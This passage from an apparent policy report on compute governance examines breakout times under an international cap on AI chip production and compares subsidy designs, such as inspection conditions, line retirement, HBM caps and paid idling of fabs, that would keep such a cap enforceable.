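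A country that left a production ban after five years might need 18 months to restart its mothballed fabs. It would then take days to make the 32,500 chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and it would finish training about 21 months after leaving. If it had decommissioned the fabs by removing or destroying the machines, it would have to rebuild the industry.

Scher and colleagues write that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might take "a decade or more" to build what it needed for a breakout. They do not show a calculation, and whether the figure is right depends on how much of the supply chain is gone.

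A decade seems too long if the fabs had been emptied but the toolmakers were still open. TSMC can build and ramp a fab in three to five years, and a government with an empty building and a trained workforce might do it faster if it could buy machines. If the toolmakers had closed as well, a decade is plausible. *The Closing Window* points out that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. SMIC still has no EUV machines seven years after the United States and the Netherlands began to keep them out of China, which also suggests that lithography is hard to copy. But China has been trying to develop the technology for the first time, and engineers who had already built such machines and still had the drawings would probably need less time.

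A country could also build dangerous AI before a decade of hardware delay was over. Scher and colleagues give the decade on the condition that algorithms do not improve. If algorithms did improve, the country would need fewer chips by the time its fabs were ready.

Although dismantling fabs would lengthen the breakout time, Scher and colleagues decided against it, partly to keep chips available for permitted uses. They also thought a less costly agreement would be easier to accept, and were optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough to stop a state that tried to build superintelligence.

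If a country leaves openly, verification can do little more than show other governments which data centres and fabs to worry about, so stopping it depends on enforcement. Under Article XII of the draft, any member may act against a country that is trying to build superintelligence, starting with sanctions and using sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The member doesn't have to wait for the Executive Council, which reviews the action afterwards. The draft requires AI chips to be kept in declared data centres partly so that others can disable them more easily.

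The value of a longer breakout time depends on which of these measures governments would really use. Whether new chips would take six months or five years hardly matters if governments would disable data centres within weeks, but it could decide the outcome if they would rely on sanctions, which can take years to have an effect. Governments would be most reluctant to attack the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. Those two countries also have the strongest AI industries, which makes the case for dismantling capacity strongest there, but other governments would find it hardest to insist that they do it.

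A country that followed the draft's withdrawal rules would have no fabs to restart, because it would have given up its chipmaking equipment during the twelve-month notice period. If a country instead ignored the rules and began switching its production lines to AI chips on the day it gave notice, it could have extra chips six months later. Inspectors would see the switch, so other governments would have several months' warning before the number of chips rose.

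### Who could use the spare capacity?

No single country can turn the world's idle capacity into AI chips, because no country has every step of the supply chain. A country that left the cap without others could count only on the plants and equipment in its own territory that kept working without foreign help.

If the United States left the cap tomorrow and Taiwan and South Korea refused to help, American fabs could make far more logic dies than the country could package or supply with memory. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, according to Tseng. Intel's packaging lines and Micron's memory would cover part of the gap. American companies would still own the largest stock of AI chips, which is another reason the stock matters more than the fabs at first.

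China can do more of the production steps at home but can make far fewer chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and cites a forecast of 2.2% in 2027. Chinese memory makers already produce HBM2, an older generation, and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026. At the rate estimated earlier for Huawei, 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would need one to two and a half months to make enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and at least 12 years to make 5 million H100-equivalents. If the United States and its allies left the cap together and kept all the present supply chains, they could make 5 million in about six weeks once their lines were running.

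China therefore has more reason than the United States to fear the other side's idle fabs, at least while the allies' lead lasts. Chinese negotiators might accept a cap only if it came with limits on how many fabs the other side could keep ready. American negotiators would worry more about what China might build during a long agreement, since the gap could narrow while the cap held down American output.

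Any country that left the cap would be limited by its dependence on foreign parts and services. China relies on Dutch and Japanese suppliers for machines, components and servicing, as Feith told the Senate. If those suppliers cut China off, its fabs would probably keep running for a while on spare parts, then lose output as machines broke down. Chinese companies also rent AI chips in data centres abroad, including in Virginia. Other governments could cut off that access on the day China left, so those chips would not count towards its stock.

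Such pressure works only if the suppliers all keep applying it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. If the Netherlands or Japan left the cap along with the United States, American fabs would lose little of the support they need.

Subsidies affect a single country's ability to add AI chips after leaving a cap more than they affect the world total. Even a fab that only moves from Taiwan gives its new host a step of the supply chain it could use without Taiwan's consent. Once the subsidised American logic, memory and packaging plants planned for 2027 to 2030 are open, the United States could make complete AI chips at home. If it left a cap, its ability to increase output would then depend much less on whether its allies agreed to join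 it.

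## Can subsidies be designed so that a cap stays possible?

Governments could use subsidies to make a later cap on AI chip output easier to enforce, mainly by requiring chipmakers to report production and admit inspectors. Using subsidies to limit capacity is harder, because a company can refuse the money or build in another country. American and European laws already give officials some say over where subsidised chipmakers expand and whose orders they fill. In 1987 Japan's government went further and pressed its chipmakers to cut output.

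### The American limit on expansion in China

A company that takes a CHIPS Act award agrees not to expand its chip factories in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The Department of Commerce's final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), extends this "guardrail" to affiliated companies, generally those linked by at least 80% ownership. It was still in force in June 2026, according to *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR).

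The award agreement records the annual capacity of each plant the company already has in those countries, measured in wafer starts for a fab and packages for a packaging plant. The department first proposed monthly figures, but chipmakers pointed out that a single month can be unusually high or low.

| Plant in a country of concern | Growth allowed over ten years |
|---|---|
| Existing plant making advanced chips | Up to 5% |
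| Existing plant making older chips | Up to 10% |
| New or expanded plant making older chips, mainly for the local market | No limit |
| Any other new plant | None |

A plant produces "mainly for the local market" if at least 85% of its output, by value, goes into finished products used in that country. The original wording mentioned only increases at existing plants. An amendment of December 2023, which NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, added the ban on new plants.

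Growth counts toward the 5% limit only if it comes from new cleanrooms, production lines or other floor space. Chipmakers had objected that routine equipment upgrades raise a plant's capacity a little every year. The department agreed, and added that floor space rarely fluctuates and is much easier to monitor than wafer starts. It rejected a request to raise the limit, although some companies complained that the limit would in practice freeze a plant's capacity for a decade.

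The floor-space test suits a ban on new construction, but it would be a poor basis for an AI chip cap. A company can install better machines in the same building, as far as export controls allow, and make more powerful chips without breaking the rule. TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto shows how much this could matter, because its new plan has far fewer wafers than the old one but far more potential AI computing power.

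The rule's definition of older chips would be more useful, because a government that wanted to subsidise only chips of little use for AI could copy most of its wording. The definition covers logic made on a 28-nanometre or older process and DRAM with features larger than 18 nanometres. It excludes any chip joined by through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through a stack of HBM.

Enforcement relies on notices and the threat of repayment:

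1. Before any significant deal that might expand a plant in a country of concern, the company must notify the department. Its chief executive certifies the notice, which gives the plant's current and planned capacity and processes.
2. The department has 90 days to make an initial decision. It can also open a review without a notice, including on information from outsiders.
3. The company has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and the department then has 60 days to make a final decision.
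4. If the deal breaks the rule, the company has 45 days to certify that it has abandoned it. Otherwise it must repay the whole award, unless the department agrees to other measures that reduce the security risk.

The Department of Commerce expected no more than ten notices a year and estimated that reviewing them would cost about $110,000. It thought companies were unlikely to expand secretly, because a new production line requires expensive machines and several years of work, and the trade press watches the industry closely.

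Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC all have fabs in China, and all three accepted these terms. Chipmakers will therefore tolerate ten-year limits on some of their plants in return for public money. But the guardrails don't limit production anywhere, and companies can still build in every other country. The restriction may have moved capacity without reducing the world total, since the department expected it to increase the need for new fabs elsewhere.

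### Europe can tell a fab whose chips to make first

The EU's 2023 Chips Act lets the European Commission require subsidised fabs to serve certain customers first during a shortage. The Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) would keep this power and extend it to the planned strategic projects, including the leading-edge fab. The EU institutions aim to adopt the new Act by mid-2027.

The Council of national governments would first have to declare a crisis, by qualified majority and for up to 12 months at a time. The chip shortage would have to be serious enough to stop the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors. The Commission could then, as a last resort, order a fab to make a given quantity of a product by a given date, at a fair price. The order would take precedence over the fab's other contracts, and customers could not claim damages for the resulting delays.

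Article 42 also covers other chip companies that accepted the possibility of such orders when they received public support. This is close to what a cap would need, because the company agrees to some public control over production as a condition of the subsidy.

Officials can require a fab to make chips for a hospital supplier or a carmaker, but they cannot tell it to make fewer chips in total. A priority order might displace AI chips on a busy production line for a few months, but only as a side effect. The Commission also cannot issue an order that the fab lacks the capacity to fill or that would put an unreasonable burden on the company.

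The Commission's powers to collect information have a similar gap. In a declared crisis, it could require every company in the supply chain to report its production capacity, with fines for false answers, but in normal times most reporting would be voluntary. Inspectors enforcing a cap would always need current figures for each fab's capacity and its actual output.

### How Japan cut memory output in 1987

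The closest precedent for a government-led cut in chip output arose from a trade dispute. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had taken most of the world DRAM market from American companies. Prices collapsed in 1985, and American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost.

In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed a five-year agreement. The United States suspended its anti-dumping cases, and Japanese companies promised not to sell chips in America below a "fair market value" that US officials calculated from each company's costs. Japan's government would monitor export prices to other countries and encourage Japanese buyers to use more foreign chips.

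The agreement did not limit output. But cheap Japanese chips were still being sold in other Asian markets, and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), the forerunner of METI, concluded that it could not keep prices up while companies made too many chips. In early 1987 it published demand forecasts and pressed manufacturers to cut output of the standard 256-kilobit DRAM by more than a tenth in a single quarter. MITI relied mainly on "administrative guidance", informal instructions that companies usually followed because they dealt with the ministry on so many other matters.

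The cuts came too late to satisfy the US government, which in April 1987 put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. DRAM prices stopped falling that year and rose sharply in 1988, when computer makers could not get enough memory. Economists disagree about how much of the rise MITI caused. Demand for computers was also recovering, and manufacturers were having trouble with the next generation of chips.

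MITI had little reason to continue once the glut became a shortage. The European Community had also complained under the GATT, the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan's price monitoring and guidance together restricted exports unlawfully. The agreement expired in 1991, and its successor dropped the minimum prices.

MITI's experience suggests that a government can reduce chip output within months, without owning the factories, when a few companies make most of the supply. That is encouraging for a limit on HBM, which only three companies make in large quantities. But the Japanese companies earned high profits from the higher prices, so they lost little by obeying. South Korea's Samsung, which MITI could not instruct, also profited and kept expanding. MITI restricted production but left the factories in place, so companies could raise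 output again when demand returned.

### Fund only fabs that accept inspection

A government could require a fab's owner to report its production and admit inspectors as a condition of a subsidy. Scher and colleagues want inspectors in chip plants as part of a treaty, and Barnett would keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to cooperate with inspectors. No one appears to have proposed tying inspection to a subsidy.

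The contract could require the owner to:

- report wafer starts, finished dies and packaged chips, with AI chips listed separately;
- let officials check those reports against records and against shipments leaving the plant;
- accept any later international limit without claiming that the government had broken the agreement.

The third term would settle the conflict between a cap and those subsidy agreements, such as Japan's, that require production. It would have no effect until a cap existed, so it should cost the company little today.

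Inspection would give other governments earlier warning that a country was switching its lines to AI chips, though it would not reduce output or lengthen breakout time. It would also give negotiators reliable production figures for setting a cap. It might also help with an obstacle that the 2025 draft leaves for later, because inspectors would already know how to count chips in a working fab.

The main weakness is that conditions on the subsidised fabs would cover only a fifth to a quarter of world output once all the planned projects are included. The planned leading-edge projects outside Taiwan come to between 101,000 and 140,000 wafers a month, while world output at the end of 2025 plus all the planned projects comes to between 506,000 and 560,000. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs receive a 5% equipment credit, but the company might give it up rather than accept foreign inspectors on its most valuable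 lines.

Governments' leverage would also vary. Japan is paying more than 40% of the expected cost of Rapidus and could set almost any condition. TSMC's American grant equals 4% of its planned investment, so the US government would have much more leverage through the 35% tax credit. The credit already carries a ten-year limit on expansion in countries of concern, similar to the one on grants, and that limit would be a model for a condition on production.

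### Retire an old line for each new one

A subsidy for a new fab could require the company to close an equivalent amount of existing capacity, perhaps in another country. No one appears to have proposed this for leading-edge chips. China has used a similar rule for steel, requiring companies to close more old capacity than they opened. Some steelmakers complied by retiring furnaces that had already stopped working, so a rule for chips would have to count only the closure of production lines in recent use.

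The rule would also have to count computing power. Suppose a company opens a line for 20,000 wafers a month and closes an older one of the same size. If each new wafer provides 50% more AI computing power, the new line adds 50% more capacity than the old one removed. To keep its total capacity constant, the company would have to close old lines that make 30,000 wafers a month.

This design fits the security argument for subsidies best of the five, at least in principle. The United States could gain a fab while the world's capacity stayed the same. But the closed line would often be in Taiwan, which would lose jobs, tax revenue and some of its importance to its allies. Closing lines would also remove capacity for making phone and PC chips. And the company would have to destroy the old machines or move them into the new fab, since otherwise it could sell them to a buyer who would restart them.

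Retiring old lines would keep breakout time from getting shorter, because spare capacity would no longer grow, but it would not make breakout time longer. It would be expensive for the company, since during a shortage a leading-edge line is worth far more than its used machines would sell for. A government would probably have to raise the subsidy to cover the loss.

### Spend the money on other chips

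Governments could instead subsidise chips that are of little use for AI. The Congressional Research Service lists prioritising older chips as an option for Congress, though it cites market demand as the reason and does not mention a cap. The American and European programmes already support some projects that make such chips.

The guardrails' definition of older chips would need some adjustment for this purpose. It excludes every chip with the raised, fin-shaped transistors that came after the 28-nanometre generation. TSMC's Dresden fab will use these transistors on its finer processes, but those lines could not make a modern AI chip. A cutoff at about 12 nanometres would probably include most car and industrial chips without helping AI much.

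Redirecting the money would do little to reduce AI chip output or change breakout time, because companies would build most leading-edge fabs without grants while demand is this strong. The main losses would be projects like Rapidus that private investors will not fund alone.

How much subsidies for older chips would improve supply security depends on which shortage a government fears. They would protect carmakers and weapons makers, which mostly need older chips, but a war over Taiwan would still cut off most leading-edge logic. More fabs for older chips could also add to a glut, since most of China's new capacity is for the same market.

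### Cap memory or packaging and leave logic alone

Most phone and PC chips don't use HBM or advanced packaging, so a government could subsidise any number of logic fabs and limit only the steps that turn logic dies into AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor HBM production, but no one appears to have proposed an international cap on memory or packaging alone.

Earlier figures allow a rough estimate of such a limit. Forecast HBM shipments for 2026 are enough for about 33 million H100-equivalents. If chips last six years, replacing worn-out ones would take 8.8 million a year, or about 27% of that memory. Memory makers could switch the wafers used for the rest back to ordinary DRAM.

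Huawei, whose output seems to be limited more by HBM than by logic dies, offers some evidence that a cap on memory would work.

Designers could evade part of a memory cap by using less memory per unit of computing power. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and counts as about 2.5 H100s, which is 115 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. The H100 has 80. At that ratio, the same memory would support 44% more computing power. A few companies, such as Cerebras and Groq, have sold AI chips that use no HBM and keep their data on the logic die. Those designs are a small part of the market today, but a tight limit on HBM would give other designers a reason to try them.

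Breakout time is the bigger problem. Unrestricted logic fabs could stockpile dies for years, and a country that left the agreement would then need only memory and packaging, which companies can expand faster than logic. Inspectors would have to count logic dies too, making the design less simple and therefore less attractive.

This design would keep supplies secure for phones, PCs and most military equipment, and it would cost governments little. South Korea would bear most of the loss, because its companies make most of the world's HBM. Other governments would probably have to compensate it.

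### Pay owners to idle or dismantle capacity

Governments pay farmers to leave land unplanted and fishing crews to scrap their boats. No one appears to have proposed paying chipmakers to idle or scrap their fabs. Scher and colleagues considered and rejected dismantling the supply chain, but they did not work out what governments would owe the owners.

TSMC's second Kumamoto fab can serve as an example. The planned investment is $17 billion, and the full capacity is reported as 15,000 wafers a month. TSMC's accounts write off machinery over five years and buildings over as many as 20. If machinery makes up 70% of the cost, which is an assumption, the yearly depreciation in the first five years is:

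($11.9 billion ÷ 5) + ($5.1 billion ÷ 20) ≈ $2.6 billion

This sum would cover the cost of the idle plant, but not TSMC's lost profit or the staff and power needed to keep the machines ready. A government paying it should subtract what taxpayers have already contributed. Under the old plan, Japan would have paid up to ¥732 billion (about $4.6 billion), or 27% of the new investment. If Japan gave the new plan the same amount, TSMC's share of the yearly depreciation would be about $1.9 billion.

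After five years the machinery has no value in the accounts, and depreciation falls to about $260 million a year. But the machines may still work well, and a fab is often most profitable once its equipment is paid for. The owner would therefore ask for much more in those years than a payment based on depreciation.

An industry-wide 80% cut in AI chip output would leave about half of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers without buyers, or 70,000 to 100,000 a month at the capacity forecast for the end of 2026. If phone and PC makers bought none of them, and every line cost as much as Kumamoto, compensation at the full rate of depreciation would cost $12 billion to $18 billion a year, about as much as the United States had paid out under the CHIPS Act by April 2026. The actual cost for logic chips should be lower, because other customers would buy some of the wafers and many lines are older, but the estimate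 excludes memory and packaging.

Buyers of AI chips could cover the cost instead of taxpayers. A replacement-level cap would allow 8.8 million H100-equivalents, so the cost would be between $1,400 and $2,000 per H100-equivalent. An H200 rented for $4.00 an hour at the end of 2025, and at that rate an owner would earn $2,000 in about three weeks of continuous rental. A levy on permitted chips therefore looks affordable, especially since a cap would probably raise rental prices.

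If governments paid to idle a fab, it would be good insurance against a war but could be making AI chips again in nine months to two years. Paying to dismantle it would add years to breakout time but remove that insurance. For the Kumamoto fab, buying out the machines after three years would cost about $4.8 billion at book value. The owner would want more in a shortage, and governments would have to make sure nobody reinstalled the machines elsewhere.

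Either kind of payment could encourage overbuilding, because companies that expected compensation for idle lines would have a reason to build extra lines before the cap took effect. Governments could prevent this by paying only for capacity that existed on a fixed date before negotiations began, much as the CHIPS Act agreements record a plant's capacity at the time of the award.

### How the designs compare

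| Design | AI chip output | Breakout time | Supply security | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund only inspected fabs | No direct effect | Unchanged, but with earlier warning | No harm | Low |
| Retire an old line for each new one | Growth slows or stops | Stops getting shorter | Better for the new host, worse for the old one | High, mostly for the company |
| Fund chips of little use for AI | Little effect during a boom | Little effect | Better for cars and weapons, worse for leading-edge chips | About the same as today |
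| Cap HBM or packaging | Large cut | Somewhat longer if inspectors also track logic dies | Little harm outside AI | Low for most governments, high for South Korea |
| Pay owners to idle fabs | Large cut | Months | Good, because the fabs can restart | Up to $12–18 billion a year for logic |
| Pay owners to dismantle fabs | Large cut | Years | Poor | Billions of dollars for each fab |

Inspection conditions are the only change in the table that governments could make now at little cost, and the others would work better if inspection were already in place. A limit on memory and packaging would do the most to reduce AI chip output while leaving other industries alone. But no design gives a country both a long breakout time and a fab it can restart quickly in a war.

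### Would chipmakers build somewhere else?

The most serious objection to all these conditions is that one country acting alone would mostly drive investment away. In the earlier invented example, a fab costs $13 billion in Arizona after the tax credit and $14.25 billion in Taiwan, so a company would accept American conditions only if they cost it less than the $1.25 billion difference. Reporting and inspection would probably cost far less, unless the company feared exposing its trade secrets. Closing a working 20,000-wafer line would almost certainly cost more, so the company would build in Taiwan.

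Past restrictions may also have pushed growth elsewhere. The Department of Commerce forecast that the guardrails would increase the need for fabs outside the restricted countries. Samsung gained from the high prices that followed Japan's memory cuts. A country that weakened its own chip industry this way might have less influence over any later negotiations.

The main subsidisers could agree on the same conditions. The United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan host nearly all the world's leading-edge logic and HBM production, so a chipmaker that disliked the shared terms would have few other places to build. China has no EUV machines, and the guardrails would stop a company that took a US grant from building an advanced fab there.

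The EU already has some experience of restraining subsidies across countries, because national aid for fabs needs the European Commission's approval. The Commission argues that acting at EU level limits subsidy races between member states. The United States, Japan and South Korea have no such authority above them. Talks on fisheries subsidies took more than two decades to produce a partial ban, but they involved over 150 governments. A chip agreement might be quicker because it could begin with five.

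Each of the five would still be tempted to offer easier terms. Taiwan and South Korea have the most to lose, because they have the largest industries and rely least on grants. An agreement to limit production would also need careful drafting under trade law because of the GATT panel's 1988 decision. If China stayed outside, its subsidised fabs could slowly take over the business the others gave up, although it now makes too few advanced wafers to do so quickly.

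Governments could avoid much of this by agreeing to put the same clause into their new subsidy contracts, requiring companies to accept inspection and production limits once all the main producers were bound by them. No company would gain by moving, because the clause would not affect it until its competitors faced the same limits. None of the American, European, Japanese or South Korean programmes appears to contain such a clause.

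The United States has the least time to add a clause that keeps a cap possible. Congress funded CHIPS Act awards only through the 2026 fiscal year, and officials can change existing agreements only with the company's consent. They could still ask for the clause when companies want other terms changed, and Congress could attach it to any extension of the tax credit. The EU and Japan have more time, because European lawmakers have not yet voted on Chips Act 2.0 and Japan has not yet settled its aid for TSMC's 3-nanometre fab.
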